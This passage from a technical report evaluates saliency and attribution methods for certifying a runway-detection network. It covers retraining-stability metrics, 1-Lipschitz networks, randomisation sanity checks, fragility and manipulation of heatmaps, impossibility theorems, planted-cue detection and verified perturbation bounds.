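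Mean generalizability (MeGe) is high when correct models have similar heatmaps:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + mean of *S*⁼)

Relative consistency (ReCo) measures how well a single threshold *γ* separates the two sets:

ReCo = max over *γ* of [ *P*(*γ*) + *Q*(*γ*) − 1 ]

*P* is the share of distances up to *γ* that come from *S*⁼, and *Q* is the share of distances above *γ* that come from *S*≠. The reasoning is that models with contradictory answers should not have the same explanation.

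Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 where both models are right, and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.6 where one is wrong. The mean of *S*⁼ is 0.2, so MeGe is 1/1.2, or 0.83. For ReCo, each distance serves as a threshold in turn, except the largest, which has nothing above it:

| Threshold *γ* | *P* | *Q* | *P* + *Q* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1 | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 2/2 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
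| 0.3 | 3/4 | 2/2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 3/5 | 1/1 | 0.60 |

ReCo is therefore 0.75. It would be 1 if the 0.25 and the 0.3 did not overlap.

MeGe needs to be used with a second metric because an edge detector, whose output never changes when the model is retrained, would get a perfect score. ReCo can detect this problem because it compares the distances between explanations when the models agree with those when they disagree, and an edge detector's distances are zero in both cases.

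ReCo has problems of its own. Fel writes in his thesis that it does not depend on the model's accuracy, but the arithmetic shows otherwise. If each distance in *S*⁼ occurred ten times instead of once, ReCo would rise from 0.75 to 0.97 with no change in how far the two sets overlap. For a runway detector that is nearly always right, *S*≠ would be tiny, and one pair of heatmaps could change the score a lot. (*P* and *Q* are not the usual true-positive and true-negative rates, although the thesis calls them that. The usual rates would give 0.67 in both cases.)

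Contradictory answers also probably do not require different heatmaps. If two detectors rely on the same pale strip, but one classifies it as a runway and the other as a taxiway, identical heatmaps would be faithful to both.

### What Fel and colleagues measured

Fel and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with a random control on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), EuroSAT (satellite images), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 50 classes of ImageNet. They used ResNet-50 models for ImageNet and versions of the smaller ResNet-18 for the other datasets. They also trained 175 models to check how both scores responded to damage to the networks, and found that both fell as the damage increased, but fidelity did not.

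On ImageNet, the two most faithful methods scored almost the same on MuFidelity, with 0.69 for Grad-CAM and 0.67 for RISE, but they differed more when the model was retrained. RISE had a MeGe of 0.66 and a ReCo of 0.59, while Grad-CAM had 0.34 and 0.35, so Fel and colleagues prefer RISE for this network. Integrated Gradients had a MeGe of 0.58 but a ReCo of only 0.16. Fel and colleagues attribute its MeGe score to the method's multiplication by the input image, which is the same for every model and makes any two heatmaps look more alike.

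Some of these figures don't fit the stated formula. The distance between two heatmaps is defined as one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. This never exceeds 1, so MeGe should never be below 0.5, and a score of 0.34 must come from a different distance or scale. Taking the absolute value is also odd, because it treats two heatmaps that rank the pixels in exactly opposite orders as identical. An applicant who wanted to use MeGe would have to redefine the distance and could not base a pass mark on the published scores.

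### 1-Lipschitz networks

Fel and colleagues' most promising result concerns the network and not the attribution method. A network *f* is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does:

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*)‖ ≤ ‖*x* − *z*‖ for all inputs *x* and *z*

Engineers can guarantee a limit on how much a change to the input alters a network's output by restricting the weights so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network then can't increase it either. If a runway detector built this way scores an image 0.4 above its threshold, no change to the image smaller than 0.4 can reverse the answer.

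The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, where both kinds of network had an accuracy of about 78%.

| Method | MeGe, ResNet-18 | MeGe, 1-Lipschitz | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
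| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every method except Grad-CAM++ improved on both scores, and the methods based on plain gradients improved most on ReCo. However, the 1-Lipschitz network had only three convolutional layers and one final layer, so it was also much smaller than the ResNet-18. A smaller network may have fewer ways to solve the task, and the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the constraint.

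A later Toulouse study used closely matched architectures. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks to minimise

E[*f* | no runway] − E[*f* | runway] + *λ* E[max(0, *m* − *y f*(*x*))]

to put it in terms of the runway detector, where *y* is 1 for a runway and −1 otherwise. The first two terms push the average scores of the two classes apart. The last penalises any image whose score is not at least *m* on the correct side of zero. This is a version of an optimal transport problem, which looks for the cheapest way to turn one collection of images into another.

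If the classes are separable and training finds the best possible *f*, the point *x* − *f*(*x*)∇*f*(*x*) provably lies on the boundary between the classes. The gradient therefore gives the direction of the smallest change that alters the answer, and the score *f*(*x*) gives its size, so a plain gradient heatmap has a definite meaning, which few other heatmaps have. However, a real network only approximates the ideal solution, and images altered along the gradient were less convincing on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, than on simpler tasks.

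On ImageNet, with a zero baseline, the gradient's MuFidelity was 0.147 for the 1-Lipschitz network and 0.049 for the ordinary one. When random noise replaced the hidden pixels, the scores were 0.240 and 0.004. These are large improvements, but a correlation of 0.24 is still weak. The 1-Lipschitz network's heatmaps also matched the regions that people consider important better than those of more than 100 other networks, which is encouraging about what the network has learned but doesn't measure fidelity. The study's stability scores compare explanations across nearby images, so they don't show whether the constraint makes explanations more stable under retraining.

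The constraint lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 75% for the ordinary network to 67%, though a version with twice as many weights reached 70%. On cats and dogs, accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%. Training took three to six times as long, so cross-training with five folds would take as long as 15 to 30 ordinary training runs. Running the finished network takes about as much computation as running the ordinary one. Other changes to training can also have side effects on explanations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that training on deliberately disturbed images makes heatmaps steadier in one respect but can make them change more under disturbances that leave the prediction unchanged.

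### Equally accurate models with different evidence

Suppose every runway in the training images has approach lights. One training run might produce a detector that responds only to the tarmac, and another might produce one that responds only to the lights. Both would be right on every test image of the same kind. Faithful heatmaps for the two detectors would have little in common, so MeGe would be low even though the attribution method worked correctly.

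The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different formulas often fit the same data about equally well, and he named this the Rashomon effect (*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025). In *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), Spieker, Betten and colleagues measured how much it affects explanations of driving scenes. They trained models to predict a car's actions from the positions and movements of nearby objects, and kept those within 5% of the best performance, which left 100 models built from decision trees and 32 neural networks.

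Spieker and colleagues compared how the models ranked the input features, using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. The average was 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the neural networks. For correct predictions, it rose to 0.40 and 0.14. The models agreed much more on the few most important features than on the full ranking. They suggest that some features may be interchangeable, or that the neural networks are larger than the task needs. However, they could not tell which disagreements came from good alternative reasons and which from bad training.

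The stability of explanations also depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 text classifiers per task on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compared those with equivalent accuracy. When the name "John" marked one class and "James" the other, the explanations were almost identical across models. When the second class had no marker, the correlation between each model's explanation for that class and the average of the other models' explanations fell to about 0.7. Explanations of a "no runway" output could be similarly unstable, since the image contains no runway for the heatmap to highlight.

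Cross-training can make it hard to tell the effects of the training data from those of the random seed. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) changed one at a time and measured how much the features chosen by gradient saliency overlapped, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. The overlap was 0.13 to 0.30 when only the training samples changed, and 0.00 to 0.06 when only the seed did. Thirteen samples is an extreme case, but the result is a reason to vary the data and the seed separately.

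There is also evidence that attribution methods cause some of the disagreement. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) examined pairs of accurate models whose explanations ranked different features first. If the difference is real, changing a model's own top feature should affect its output more than the other model's. With SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, this failed for 76% of such pairs on house prices and 66% on wine quality. Only about a tenth of all pairs disagreed, and both datasets are small tables of numbers. SHAP also doesn't measure the effect of one small change, so a failure doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. Even so, a low MeGe alone can't show whether the models differ or the method is unreliable.

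### What retraining can show about one frozen network

The certifier approves a single network with fixed weights. If the applicant claims that this network doesn't depend on approach lights, the heatmaps of four retrained versions are mostly irrelevant, and fidelity on the approved network matters more. The claim could be true of the approved network but not of the others, and requiring a high MeGe would penalise heatmaps that correctly showed this difference.

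Retraining is more relevant to claims about the training process, which are part of learning assurance. An applicant who claims that a process reliably produces detectors that use the runway needs evidence from several detectors trained that way. Stability also matters when a manufacturer retrains the network to add new airports, because the old heatmaps are weak evidence about the new version unless explanations have proved stable.

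Differences between explanations may also be a sign that the models will behave differently in untested conditions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) used formal verification to confirm that several decision-making programs behaved identically in the original setting. Their attributions still differed, and so did their behaviour once conditions changed. This doesn't establish that the attributions could have predicted which program would fail, but it suggests that engineers who find two equally accurate detectors with different heatmaps should look for images on which the detectors disagree.

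For the approach lights, engineers could train several detectors, compute their heatmaps, and run the detectors on pairs of synthetic images with the lights on and off. If the heatmaps differ over the lights and the scores fall by different amounts, the detectors use different evidence, and the applicant can choose one that doesn't rely on the lights. If the heatmaps differ but the scores all change in the same way, the attribution method is the most likely cause. Engineers should also run any method that uses random masks several times on a single network, to see how much its heatmaps vary without retraining.

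An applicant could instead claim only what all the good models support. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot et al., 2021) illustrates this with five networks trained on data from a known formula in which two inputs play identical roles. Four networks ranked one of these inputs first, and the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked the other first. Averaging would have hidden the fifth network's result and suggested a difference that the formula doesn't contain. All five networks ranked both inputs above a third, and the third above a fourth, so Laberge and colleagues keep those statements and leave the first two unranked.

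For a runway, the models might all agree that the tarmac matters more than the sky, but not on how to rank the left and right edge lines. Laberge and colleagues' method covers every sufficiently accurate model of a given type, but only for types simpler than deep networks. An applicant with a handful of retrained detectors could report only that those detectors agreed, and another training run might still produce one that disagrees.

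## Evidence that heatmaps can misreport what a model computes

Cross-training compares heatmaps from several working networks. Another test compares heatmaps from a working network with those from a network whose weights are random. A runway detector with random weights can't tell a runway from a field, so a heatmap that shows what the detector has learned should change a lot when its weights are randomized. In 2018, researchers found that some popular kinds of heatmap hardly changed.

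### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. For model parameter randomisation, they reset a trained network's weights to random values, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and computed a new heatmap at each step. For data randomisation, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They used Inception v3 (an ImageNet classifier) and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

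Plain gradients and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled, much like the output of an edge detector. The method works backwards through the layers like the ordinary gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way, which gives crisp outlines of objects.

In the Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, because the method multiplies by the input, which copies the image into the heatmap. But the signs of the scores became random almost as soon as the last layer did. An engineer who displayed only the scores' absolute values could therefore mistake a useless detector's heatmap for a good one's.

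Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same failure in a family of methods that includes common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods start with a relevance score at the output and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Many pass on only positive contributions, so each step multiplies the scores by a matrix of non-negative numbers. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, multiplying by a long chain of such matrices gives nearly the same result whatever the starting scores.

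Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one. Relevance starts as (1, 0) for the "runway" output and (0, 1) for the "taxiway" output. One layer down, the pairs are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers, they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and after ten the two pairs are the same to six decimal places. The two heatmaps would look identical, although the network gives the two classes different scores.

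On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the affected methods produced almost the same heatmap for the correct class as for a random one. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix, was the only method in this family to pass. Methods that use the ordinary gradient or only the network's outputs, including all the Xplique methods compared earlier, can't fail in this way. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept guided backpropagation's heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random, so the original result was somewhat exaggerated.

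*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these heatmaps represent the input information the network uses but do not score the inputs. On this view, an engineer could still learn something from them but should not read brightness as importance.

### Objections to the test

A heatmap can also look the same for a trained network and a random one because of the images rather than the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so both networks may respond to it. They made a harder task by pairing photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and training a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed the sanity check on this task because it highlighted the espresso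 for the trained network and both pictures for the random one.

This shows that whether a method passes the test can depend on the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Their result doesn't refute Sixt and colleagues' finding, which concerns the later layers, because Yona and Greenfeld replaced the whole network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomisation test, which randomises the model's weights, but clearly beat gradient methods when the researchers blurred the regions each heatmap marked as important. Fidelity metrics such as this blurring test are also unreliable, so the conflict alone doesn't show which test is wrong. But Binder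 and colleagues found two faults in the randomisation test.

One is the measure of similarity. Researchers often compare heatmaps *A* and *B* with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and contains the factor

(2*σ*_AB + *C*) / (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² + *C*)

where *σ*_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a small patch, *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If both heatmaps are random speckle, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which flatters them in this test.

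The other fault is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to grass, no weights above them can make the grass affect the output, so a faithful heatmap must leave it dark both before and after scrambling. Strongly active features also tend to stay influential. According to a theorem in the paper, if one set of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, then under random weights the weaker set's contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the stronger set only about 3% of the time. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

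Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In their first version, they averaged each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image and scrambled the network from the bottom up. This reduced the largest gap between methods' SSIM scores from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain only about a tenth of the gap. Their second version measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes when the whole network is scrambled, instead of comparing heatmaps directly. None of the ten methods they tested was consistently best.

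An applicant could avoid some of these problems by comparing heatmaps for two classes on the same image, as Sixt and colleagues did. This comparison tests the trained network rather than a damaged one. If an image shows both a runway and a taxiway, identical heatmaps for the two outputs would be a bad sign.

### Filtering noise out of gradients

Noise is also a problem in gradient heatmaps. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, a study from the Toulouse group and its partners, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of it to high-frequency artefacts, patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. For example, gradients of 3, −1, 3, −1 along a row of pixels are a steady value of 1 plus an alternating pattern of 2, −2, 2, −2. Filtering out the alternation leaves 1, 1, 1, 1.

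Their method, FORGrad, removes everything above a cut-off frequency that they choose separately for each network architecture. They report that it consistently improved gradient-based methods and made them competitive with slower methods that mask the image thousands of times. This would save an applicant a lot of computing time on a large set of approach images.

Filtering can make a real signal easier to see, but it can't add information that the gradient lacks. The filter's cut-off is another setting for an applicant to fix in advance, without tuning it to a fidelity score. In a randomisation test that uses SSIM, a filtered heatmap might do worse than a noisy one even if the filtered heatmap is more faithful.

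### Randomisation tests on current vision models

Most of the original results concern convolutional networks and don't transfer reliably to vision transformers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tested how heatmaps responded to random weights and to shuffled pixels. In one test, Grad-CAM's sensitivity was near zero on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, so an applicant using such a model could not rely on Grad-CAM's pass from 2018.

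The measure of similarity still affects the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared heatmaps from a small transformer for medical images before and after scrambling every weight. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for heatmaps with the same proportions, was 0.628 for Integrated Gradients and 0.963 for the model's built-in heatmap. Scrambling had partly reversed the built-in heatmap's ranking of patches, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Cosine similarity alone would suggest that this heatmap barely depends on the weights, and so fails the test.

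RISE also had a cosine similarity close to 1, although its ranking got worse. This may be because RISE adds a large constant to every score. For the function 2*x*₁ + *x*₂*x*₃, the RISE scores are (2.25, 1.5, 1.5, 1.25). Swapping the highest and lowest scores, those of the tarmac and the sky, would reverse the ranking, but the cosine similarity between the old and new scores would still be 0.91.

Methods designed for transformers have done better in their inventors' own tests. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that its maps for the transformer DeiT-small broke down completely when the model's weights were randomized, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also found large changes in its maps. For object detection, which is closer to what a runway system does, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining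 Object Detectors* (2023) found that explanations of the detector EfficientDet-D0 passed the checks.

Researchers now tend to treat passing the test as a minimum requirement. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task.

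### Changing the heatmap but not the answer

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter its heatmap as much as possible without changing the network's answer. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces their examples for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. The original and altered images look identical to a person, but the bright area of the heatmap moves away from the object.

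A heatmap can change sharply between two nearby inputs that give the same output. For example, a small network can compute the function max(*x*₁, *x*₂) exactly. The function's output is 1 at both (1, 0.999) and (0.999, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline switches in the same way, while the Shapley values stay at about 0.5 each. The function is also 1-Lipschitz, so limiting how fast a network's output can change does not by itself keep its gradients stable.

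Both gradients in this example are correct, since the function responds to a different input at each point. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly concede that a successful attack doesn't imply that the attribution method is broken. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues also blamed the shape of the network's output surface in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*.

Protecting a model's prediction from attack doesn't necessarily protect its heatmap. On 1,000 small photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the change that most affected the heatmap was roughly at right angles to the change that most affected the prediction. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) found that heatmaps could change greatly even when an attack failed to alter the prediction. Bayesian networks, which combine the outputs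 of many possible sets of weights, had considerably more stable heatmaps.

If deliberate changes to an image that are too small to see can move the heatmap's bright area, ordinary camera noise might move it too, though probably less. This matters for certification, where attackers are not the main concern. An applicant could measure the effect by adding realistic sensor noise to each test image and recording how much the heatmap changes.

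People can also manipulate a heatmap by changing the model. Sixt and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built a biased classifier designed so that LIME and SHAP don't reveal its bias, and Viering and others, who could alter Grad-CAM heatmaps at will by slightly changing the network's architecture. Someone could similarly build a runway detector that relies on approach lights but ignores them in images with grey patches, which LIME creates and which never occur in flight. LIME would then fail to show that the detector relies on the lights.

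A manufacturer would have to do this on purpose, and the training records and independent reviews of learning assurance would make it hard to conceal. The same problem is more likely to arise by accident, because masked images are unlike those the network will process in service, and the network may not rely on the same features in both.

### What additive scores can't establish

An engineer may want to know whether a detector's output would change if the approach lights were slightly dimmer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, using Integrated Gradients or SHAP scores to answer this kind of question is no better than guessing.

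The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

There are two further assumptions. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the engineer is asking about, as black does for a question about slight dimming. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

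Three imaginary detectors show why the scores are uninformative. Each has one input, the brightness of the lights, and its output changes linearly between the values in the table. The lights are at full brightness in the image, and the baseline is black.

| Detector | Output at brightness 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Attribution score | Effect of dimming from 1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
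| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | None |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Falls by 0.25 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | Falls by 0.25 |

Completeness requires each detector's score to equal its output at 1 minus its output at 0. Detectors A and B have the same score, although only B reacts to slight dimming. Detector C reacts to slight dimming exactly as B does, but its score is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the image and any score, some model has both.

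They state the consequence in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide whether the output depends on a feature. The test's sensitivity is the probability of detecting a dependence that exists, and its specificity is the probability of finding none when there is none, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both.

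Training might never produce the least favourable models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For simple functions of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction of change at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

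The image results are weaker evidence against heatmaps than they look, because each feature was a single pixel. Engineers read heatmaps by region, and a small change to one pixel usually has little effect on a network's output. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so reading heatmaps by region doesn't avoid its conclusion.

The engineer can avoid this problem by asking instead what happens when the lights go out completely. If a black patch is a fair substitute for unlit lamps, the scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 are exactly right for the three detectors. But such scores are wrong when inputs interact. In the function 2*x*₁ + *x*₂*x*₃, each painted line scores 0.5, but hiding either one lowers the output by 1.

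The plain gradient also escapes the theorem for sufficiently small changes, and every method in the study is reliable on a linear model. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly. If its output can change at a rate of at most *L*, and the engineer wants to detect an effect of size *ε* within a range *δ* of one input, the probability of finding it in *n* random trials is at least

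1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. The method is impractical for all the pixels of an image, but feasible for a few physical quantities such as the brightness of the lights or the density of haze. Engineers who use a 1-Lipschitz network also have the advantage of knowing *L*.

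Scoring groups of features together may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a separate score for each feature can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. For the runway, a grouped explanation would give 2 to the tarmac and 1 to the pair of painted lines, with no need to divide the 1. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested heatmap methods on data built from logical rules, where the necessary information is known. Every method they analysed missed some of it in at least some scenarios. (Logicians have separate objections to Shapley values.)

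### Cues that nobody suspects

Engineers often want heatmaps to reveal spurious cues, features that accompany the right answer in the training data but aren't good reasons for it. Approach lights would be a spurious cue if the detector had to work without them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heatmaps help when the engineer doesn't already suspect the cue.

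The researchers planted a cue in the training images of one class, using a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class, and as clean if no planted cue moved more than 10%. The table gives SSIM scores for the tag on hand X-rays. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

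| Method | Faulty network's heatmap of a tagged image, compared with the tag | Clean network's heatmap of a tagged image, compared with the tag | Faulty and clean networks' heatmaps of an untagged image, compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

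All four methods marked the tag when it was present and the network relied on it, but they marked it only somewhat less when the network was clean. Some of these false alarms may be partly justified, because the researchers judged whether a network was clean only by whether the tag changed its answers, and the tag could still affect the scores. Even so, an engineer who saw the tag highlighted in a heatmap could not conclude that the network depended on it.

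On images without the tag, high similarity between the two networks' heatmaps means the heatmaps give no warning of the fault, so guided backpropagation's score of 0.75 is clearly bad. The other methods' heatmaps differed between the two networks, but retraining a good network also changes its heatmaps, and an engineer with only the faulty network would have nothing to compare its heatmaps with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred-background cue, even when the researchers knew about it. In an accompanying study with 200 people, those who had not been told about the cue did not consistently reject the faulty networks.

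*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues after all, and it offers a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. The comparison uses cues that the researchers planted, so it can help an applicant choose a method but can't show that a particular detector doesn't rely on an unknown cue.

More recent experiments explain both the misses and the false alarms. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to identify sheep by an artificial patch in the training images. When it misclassified a test image of a sheep without the patch, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. No heatmap of that image could have shown the cause, because the patch wasn't there. The researchers found the cause by tracing the error to the training images that had influenced it most, and then to the regions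 within them. Similarly, if a detector missed a runway because the runway lights were off, the heatmap might highlight only the tarmac.

False alarms may come from features that stand out visually. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution scores follow how conspicuous a feature is rather than how much it helps with the task. It questions one of the best-known successes of heatmaps, a 2019 study in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark occurred mainly with one class, but if heatmaps highlight conspicuous features regardless of their use, the highlighting is weak evidence that LRP had detected the network's reliance on the watermark. Approach lights are bright points on a dark background, so the same doubt would apply to heatmaps that highlight them.

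Other recent work looks for patterns across a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models. This is more rigorous than inspecting heatmaps one at a time, but it works best when the cue is in roughly the same place in every image. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses unknown cues whose position varies. It groups heatmaps with similar spatial patterns, then intervenes on the marked regions inside the trained model to see whether the model's performance changes. The intervention would be the more useful evidence for an applicant, because it tests whether the model relies on the regions that the heatmaps mark.

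### Which failures affect which methods

The table omits Sobol and HSIC because the experiments described here did not include them. The theorem does not apply to these methods because their scores don't add up to the change in output, but a model that recognises masked images could still make their heatmaps misleading, as it does with LIME.

| Method | Random weights | Manipulation | Impossibility theorem | Planted cues |
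|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes, though noise flatters its score | Small changes to the image | Escapes for very small changes | Marks a visible tag, with false alarms; misses blur |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the image's outline remains | Small changes to the image | Applies | Marks a visible tag, with false alarms; misses blur |
| Grad-CAM | Changed on Inception v3; near-zero sensitivity in one check on transformers | Changes to the architecture | Not covered | Can't show a cue that is absent from the test image |
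| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes when later layers are random | No result | Not covered | Marks a visible tag best, with the most false alarms |
| LRP, positive contributions only | Hardly changes when later layers are random | No result | No result | Highlighted a real watermark, but the reason is disputed |
| RISE | Proportions hardly change, but the ranking does | No result | Not covered | No result |
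| LIME | No result | A model built to deceive it | Not covered, but close to guessing on images | No result |
| SHAP | No result | A model built to deceive it | Applies | No result |

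## Explanations backed by formal proofs

RISE, LIME and Sobol test only a sample of the possible changes to an image, so an applicant can't rule out that an untested change would affect the network's answer. Two lines of research with roots in Toulouse replace the sample with a proof that covers every change of a given kind. One produces heatmaps, and the other produces lists of pixels that are enough to determine the network's answer.

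### Bounding the output over a region

Verified perturbation analysis calculates limits that a network's output can't cross for any input close to a given one. For an image *x* and a maximum change *ε*, it finds two numbers such that

lower limit ≤ *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≤ upper limit, for every change *δ* no larger than *ε*

In the simplest version, a program replaces each pixel with a range. If *ε* is 0.1, a brightness of 0.6 becomes the range 0.5 to 0.7. Each layer then turns ranges into new ranges, so one pass through the network covers the infinitely many images within the original ranges. For example, if *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.2 and 0.4, a unit that computes max(0, 2*a* − *b*) must return a value between 0.6 and 1.2.

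The limits are safe but may be much too wide. Suppose a network computes *a* in two places and later subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the program treats the copies as independent and returns −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up from layer to layer. Better methods write each unit's limits as linear formulas in the inputs, so that such terms cancel. Exact methods leave no excess width, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

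### EVA

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, turn these limits into a heatmap. Their method, EVA, is based on the "adversarial overlap", the largest lead that any rival class can gain over the predicted class within the region. The program can't compute this exactly, but it can compute a bound:

overlap bound = highest upper limit of any rival class − lower limit of the predicted class

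If the bound is below zero, no change within the region can alter the answer. The program calculates the bound once with the whole image free to change and again with one cell held fixed, and the difference between the two bounds is that cell's score.

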